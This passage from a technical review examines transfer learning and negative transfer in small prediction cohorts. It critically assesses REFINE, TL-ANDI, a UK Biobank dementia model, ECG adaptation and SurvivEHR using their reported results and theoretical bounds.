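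Transfer can bias the target model even when the source and target relations are identical. Boharon and Dar study linear source models with more coefficients than training examples. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the minimum-norm fit multiplies the true coefficients, on average, by the ratio of examples to coefficients. With 100 examples and 400 coefficients, the fitted coefficients average a quarter of their true values. Pulling the target model toward many such source models averages out their noise but not this shrinkage. Multiplying the source coefficients by four removes the bias but increases the variance, which more source models can reduce. Large networks also tend to have more weights than training examples, though the exact shrinkage factor applies only to linear models.

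### REFINE

Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a remedy for frozen features that miss something. Their method, REFINE, has four steps:

1. Pass each target person's predictors through the frozen source network and record the features.
2. Pass the same predictors through a second network, the encoder, which has learned nothing yet.
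3. Join the two sets of outputs and put a new last layer on top.
4. Train the encoder and the last layer together on the target data, leaving the source network unchanged.

The theory covers a simple version, wᵀφ(x) + u h(x), where h is the encoder and u its weight. If the source features are useless, w can go to zero and the encoder can learn the whole relation. If they capture almost everything, the encoder only has to learn r. This is a residual correction like the earlier ones, but it can be nonlinear and it also reweights the source features.

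Let n be the number of target people, q the number of predictors and a the smoothness of r (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it). Let ρ measure the size of r, including how sharply it bends. With an encoder of suitable size, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

$$\rho^{\frac{2q}{2a+q}}\;n^{-\frac{2a}{2a+q}}+\frac{p}{n}$$

The first part is the error from learning what the source features miss, and the second is the error from weighting the p features. With ten predictors and a smoothness of about 2, halving the first part takes a target cohort 11 times as large. Good source features help a great deal, because reducing ρ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the first part to about 4% of its original size. The second part halves when the target cohort doubles.

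For a fixed ρ and p, the error falls at the best rate that training from scratch can achieve. Matching this rate does not rule out negative transfer. The guarantee also compares the worst cases over a class of possible relations, not the errors for the relation in a particular cohort. Xu and colleagues prove a further result for a single fixed relation, but it includes a remainder that vanishes only as n grows. If the target-only error also goes to zero, this remainder could be larger than that error.

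The p/n part of the bound is a particular problem in small cohorts. In most of the image experiments, the convolutional source network had 2,560 features and the target training set had 4,000 images, so p/n was 0.64. Including the omitted logarithm raises this to about 5. The theory scales outcomes so that always predicting zero has an excess error of at most 1, so with a constant of 1 the bound would be uninformative.

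The theorem for data-enriched regression is 12 years older than the work of Xu and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first theoretical work to ensure protection against negative transfer. For linear models, the older theorem is also stronger, because it bounds the error itself rather than its rate.

### How REFINE performed

The main experiments used small photographs (from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL), drawings, handwritten digits and product reviews. The table shows the percentage of test examples each model classified correctly.

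| Source and target | Target training examples | Target-only | Frozen features | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 4,000 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| Clip art to sketches | 1,000 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| USPS digits to MNIST digits | 100 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| Book reviews to kitchen reviews | 400 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
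| DVD reviews to electronics reviews | 400 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |

Frozen features did worse than the target-only network in five of the seven cases, while REFINE did worse in only one. In that case, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, REFINE lost 2.2 points, which is clear negative transfer because the loss is several times the variation Xu and colleagues report for either score. Some gains are less certain, since the target-only score on MNIST varied by nearly 9 points and an 8-point gain could be partly luck.

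Another set of experiments used corrupted source labels. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 source labels were wrong, frozen features classified 19.5% of target images correctly, while REFINE and the target-only network both classified 56.6% correctly. With 40% wrong, REFINE reached 66.2% and frozen features alone 65.5%, so the encoder added little when the source was still useful. REFINE did not always avoid harm. With transformer networks and source labels swapped between similar classes, it scored 14.9% on CIFAR-100, against 16.2% for the target-only network.

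The tests on tables of records resemble a small cohort most closely, with 100 target training examples per class. These are the AUCs for the larger of two networks:

| Outcome | Source labels | Target-only | Pooling | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Correct | 0.833 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Income | 80% flipped | 0.834 | 0.639 | 0.828 |
| Credit | Correct | 0.725 | 0.754 | 0.736 |
| Credit | 80% flipped | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.687 |
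| Diabetes | Correct | 0.576 | 0.626 | 0.593 |
| Diabetes | 80% flipped | 0.577 | 0.585 | 0.567 |
| Exam performance | Correct | 0.858 | 0.830 | 0.865 |
| Exam performance | 80% flipped | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0.863 |

With correct labels, REFINE captured roughly 40% of the gain from pooling for income, credit and diabetes. With flipped labels, it avoided most of the harm that pooling caused in predicting income and credit, but it performed worse than the target-only network for three of the four outcomes. These losses are mostly small compared with the variation between runs, but they do not fit the paper's statement that REFINE maintains or slightly improves performance under heavy label noise.

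REFINE has a clearer advantage when the target data include a predictor that the source network never saw. Xu and colleagues used scGPT, a network pretrained on gene activity in single cells, to identify regions of a human lymph node. The target data also included each cell's location. With 1,000 labelled cells, models using only the scGPT features had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.24 to 0.29. A network trained from scratch with the locations reached about 0.47, and REFINE reached about 0.52. A hospital could use REFINE in the same way to add a useful test that is missing from the source database.

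### Choosing records for a tabular foundation model

Lin and Li's method, TL-ANDI, chooses which source records to put into TabPFN's limited context:

1. Split the target cohort into two halves, one for fitting and one for validation.
2. Replace each source person's outcome with a weighted average of the outcomes of similar source people, which is less noisy.
3. Have TabPFN predict the outcome of every source person from the target fitting half alone. The gap Δ between this prediction and the averaged outcome estimates how far the two cohorts' relations differ at that point.
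4. Select up to a fixed number of source records that resemble the people to be predicted and have small gaps.
5. Use the selected records as context to predict outcomes for the target cohort and the new people. Then use the target people's prediction errors as a second context, and add the predicted errors to the predictions for the new people.

In step 4, the cost of matching new person j to source person i is

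$$\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\Delta_i^2$$

and the algorithm adds records one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the total cost of everyone's cheapest match. Suppose λ is 1. A source person at squared distance 0.5 with a gap of 1 costs 1.5, while one at squared distance 1 with a gap of 0.2 costs 1.04, so the method prefers the less similar person whose outcome fits the target better.

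The method tries 40 combinations of λ and the averaging width, plus a target-only TabPFN, and keeps the candidate with the lowest error in the validation half. With 50 validation people and a loss between 0 and 1, the validation bound that guarantees against negative transfer allows an extra loss of 0.54, which is too much to be useful. The bound is also relative to a target-only model fitted to only half the cohort. In the experiments, Lin and Li refitted the chosen model to the whole cohort, which lowered its error.

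The simulations had 150 target people, 20,000 source people and ten predictors. The table shows excess errors with room for 1,000 source records and a linear difference between the cohorts. In the second row, half of the source people came from a population much less like the target.

| Source | Target-only | Random records | Random, averaged outcomes | Selected records | TL-ANDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
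| One population | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Two populations | 0.98 | 1.67 | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With a single source population, selecting the records didn't help, and the improvement over random records came from the averaged outcomes. With two populations, random records caused severe negative transfer even with a subsequent correction, whereas selected records produced a gain. The target-only TabPFN is a reasonable comparator. In the first row, an ordinary linear regression on the 150 target people would have an error of roughly 0.9, because it cannot fit the curves in the simulated outcome.

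Step 3 is likely to be the weak point in a very small cohort. The gaps come from a target-only model fitted to 75 people or fewer, so a large gap may reflect that model's error rather than a real difference between the cohorts.

Lin and Li also tested TL-ANDI on 2015 US survey data about diabetes. They divided the respondents into six groups by age and sex, and drew 100 people from one group as the target and 20,000 from the others as the source. Among young women and young men, the simpler ways of borrowing from the source made more errors than the target-only model, and TL-ANDI avoided these extra errors. TL-ANDI was best or close to best in most of the six groups. Half of the respondents had diabetes or prediabetes, so the test does not cover rare outcomes.

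### Dementia in UK Biobank

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations*, fine-tuned a network for Black and Asian participants in UK Biobank. They first trained it on 472,120 White participants, 7,745 of whom developed dementia. The network had 282 predictors in 27 categories, with a separate subnetwork for each category and another that decided how much weight each should get. The target cohorts had 133 Black and 152 Asian participants with dementia. These are the AUCs in the fifth of each group held out for testing, with 95% confidence intervals:

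| Model | Black participants | Asian participants |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the group alone | 0.807 (0.709–0.896) | 0.745 (0.659–0.819) |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.903 (0.827–0.961) | 0.835 (0.763–0.894) |
| UKB-DRP, an existing score | 0.849 (0.763–0.922) | 0.827 (0.761–0.887) |

The intervals for the two networks overlap in both groups, because the test sets contained only about 27 and 30 people with dementia. But both networks were tested on the same participants, so if their AUCs had a correlation of 0.5 across test samples, each gain would be a little over two standard errors.

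The target-only comparator is weak because it is a deep network with 282 predictors, and its training data included only about 80 Black and 91 Asian participants with dementia after Liang and colleagues set aside data for testing and tuning. Among Black participants, the Dementia Risk Score, a simple published formula, scored the same 0.807 without refitting. A lasso or ridge regression fitted to each group's own data would have been a fairer comparator.

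The comparison also does not show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because Liang and colleagues do not report how the White participants' network performed without it. UKB-DRP, developed on UK Biobank data without separate versions for each group, came within 0.008 of the fine-tuned network among Asian participants. Its developers may have used some of the test participants to develop it, which would inflate its performance.

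The AUCs of 0.903 and 0.835 are for the network, not the risk scores in the study's web calculator. To build those scores, Liang and colleagues took the network's 43 most important predictors for Black participants and 42 for Asian participants, then fitted ordinary regressions in each group. The scores therefore take little from the network beyond the choice of predictors. There were about three cases of dementia per predictor, so the scores' coefficients are probably noisy.

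### Electrocardiograms and the number of labels

The best way to adapt a network depends on how many target labels are available. In *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, Wang and Lu (2026) trained a small network on 38 measurements, such as heart rate and wave heights, from each of 7,371 German electrocardiograms, then adapted it to Chinese ones. The table shows the average AUC over the four diagnoses with enough Chinese cases, and the average gap between predicted and observed risks.

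| Labelled Chinese recordings | Frozen features: AUC | Frozen features: gap | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 (5%) | 0.795 | 0.035 | 0.778 | 0.132 |
| 319 (10%) | 0.807 | 0.025 | 0.803 | 0.114 |
| 638 (20%) | 0.816 | 0.019 | 0.825 | 0.077 |
| 1,596 (50%) | 0.829 | 0.017 | 0.850 | 0.030 |

Without adaptation, the AUC was 0.754. Frozen features ranked patients better than fine-tuning did with 319 labels or fewer, and fine-tuning was better with 638 or more. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, because training a new last layer estimates 260 weights and full fine-tuning estimates 31,245. The differences in AUC at the smaller sizes are within the margin of error, but the differences in calibration are large. After fine-tuning with 159 labels, predicted risks were off by 13 percentage points on average.

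The network transferred much better for some diagnoses than for others. For an enlarged left ventricle, the unadapted network had an AUC of 0.919 in German patients and 0.920 in Chinese patients. For a depressed ST segment, a possible sign of poor blood supply to the heart, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.614, and fitting a new last layer with half the labels raised it only to 0.707. Wang and Lu also tried a training penalty that pushed the German and Chinese features toward the same distribution. The penalty did not improve the unadapted network, and at its strongest it lowered the AUC to 0.742.

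The study cannot detect negative transfer because it has no model trained on the Chinese recordings alone. Such a model could have been a logistic regression on the 38 measurements, which would have needed fewer coefficients per diagnosis than the new last layer, which used 64 features. Wang and Lu instead compare their results with the network's AUC of 0.859 in German patients, who may have been easier to rank. The small label counts are also a little optimistic because the researchers made sure that each sample included up to five cases of every diagnosis, which a hospital could do only if it already knew some of the diagnoses.

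Without adaptation, the network had an AUC of 0.642 (interval 0.546 to 0.735) on 48 long US recordings made with two leads instead of twelve.

### Primary care records

Fine-tuning fell short of local training in a test between Spain and the UK. Researchers used the health records of about 1.5 million people aged 65 or over in each country to train networks to predict death within a year, then fine-tuned each network on the other country's records. Fine-tuning improved performance in the new country by 1.8% to 15.5%, but the fine-tuned networks still performed 14% to 20% worse than networks trained there from the start. Fine-tuning can therefore leave much of the source's bias in place even when target data are plentiful, though it may still help in small cohorts.

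*SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) compares pretraining with local training and simpler models. Its model is a transformer network trained on the primary care records of 23 million patients in England to predict each patient's next diagnosis, test or prescription and when it will occur. Without fine-tuning, the model predicted five-year risks in people with type 2 diabetes with a C-index of only 0.561 for hypertension and 0.555 for cardiovascular disease. The bias comes partly from the task, since the model was trained to predict the next event rather than a disease over five years.

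When fine-tuned on 572,096 patients, the pretrained network had a C-index of 0.824 for hypertension, compared with 0.816 for the same network trained from scratch. The gain was larger for cardiovascular disease, where the C-index was 0.691 with pretraining and 0.648 without. Pretraining helped most when fewer than 100,000 patients were available, but most small cohorts have far fewer than that.

Gadd and colleagues then limited the target data to North East England. In this table, BEHRT is another network pretrained on health records, and the figures are C-indices.

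| Five-year outcome | Cox regression | SurvivEHR from scratch | SurvivEHR pretrained | BEHRT pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.776 | 0.524 | 0.825 | 0.668 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.666 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.573 |
| Further long-term conditions | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.640 | 0.573 |

For cardiovascular disease, a penalised Cox regression ranked patients better than the pretrained SurvivEHR, even though the regression used only each patient's most recent values. By the stricter definition, this is negative transfer in ranking but not in the accuracy of the predicted risks, where SurvivEHR had a slightly better Brier score (0.0400 compared with 0.0415). Pretraining improved BEHRT on all three outcomes, but it still did worse than Cox regression on each.

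The largest apparent benefit of pretraining, for hypertension, depends on comparison with a network trained from scratch in the North East that scored barely above chance. The same design trained from scratch in London reached 0.813. The pretrained network's gain over Cox regression, 0.049, is a better guide to its benefit.

Gadd and colleagues also fine-tuned the network in one region and tested it in the other. Pretraining raised the C-index in 11 of the 12 combinations of outcome, training region and test region. The exception was cardiovascular disease in London, where a network trained from scratch on North East patients scored 0.643 and the pretrained one scored 0.635, a difference small enough to be chance.
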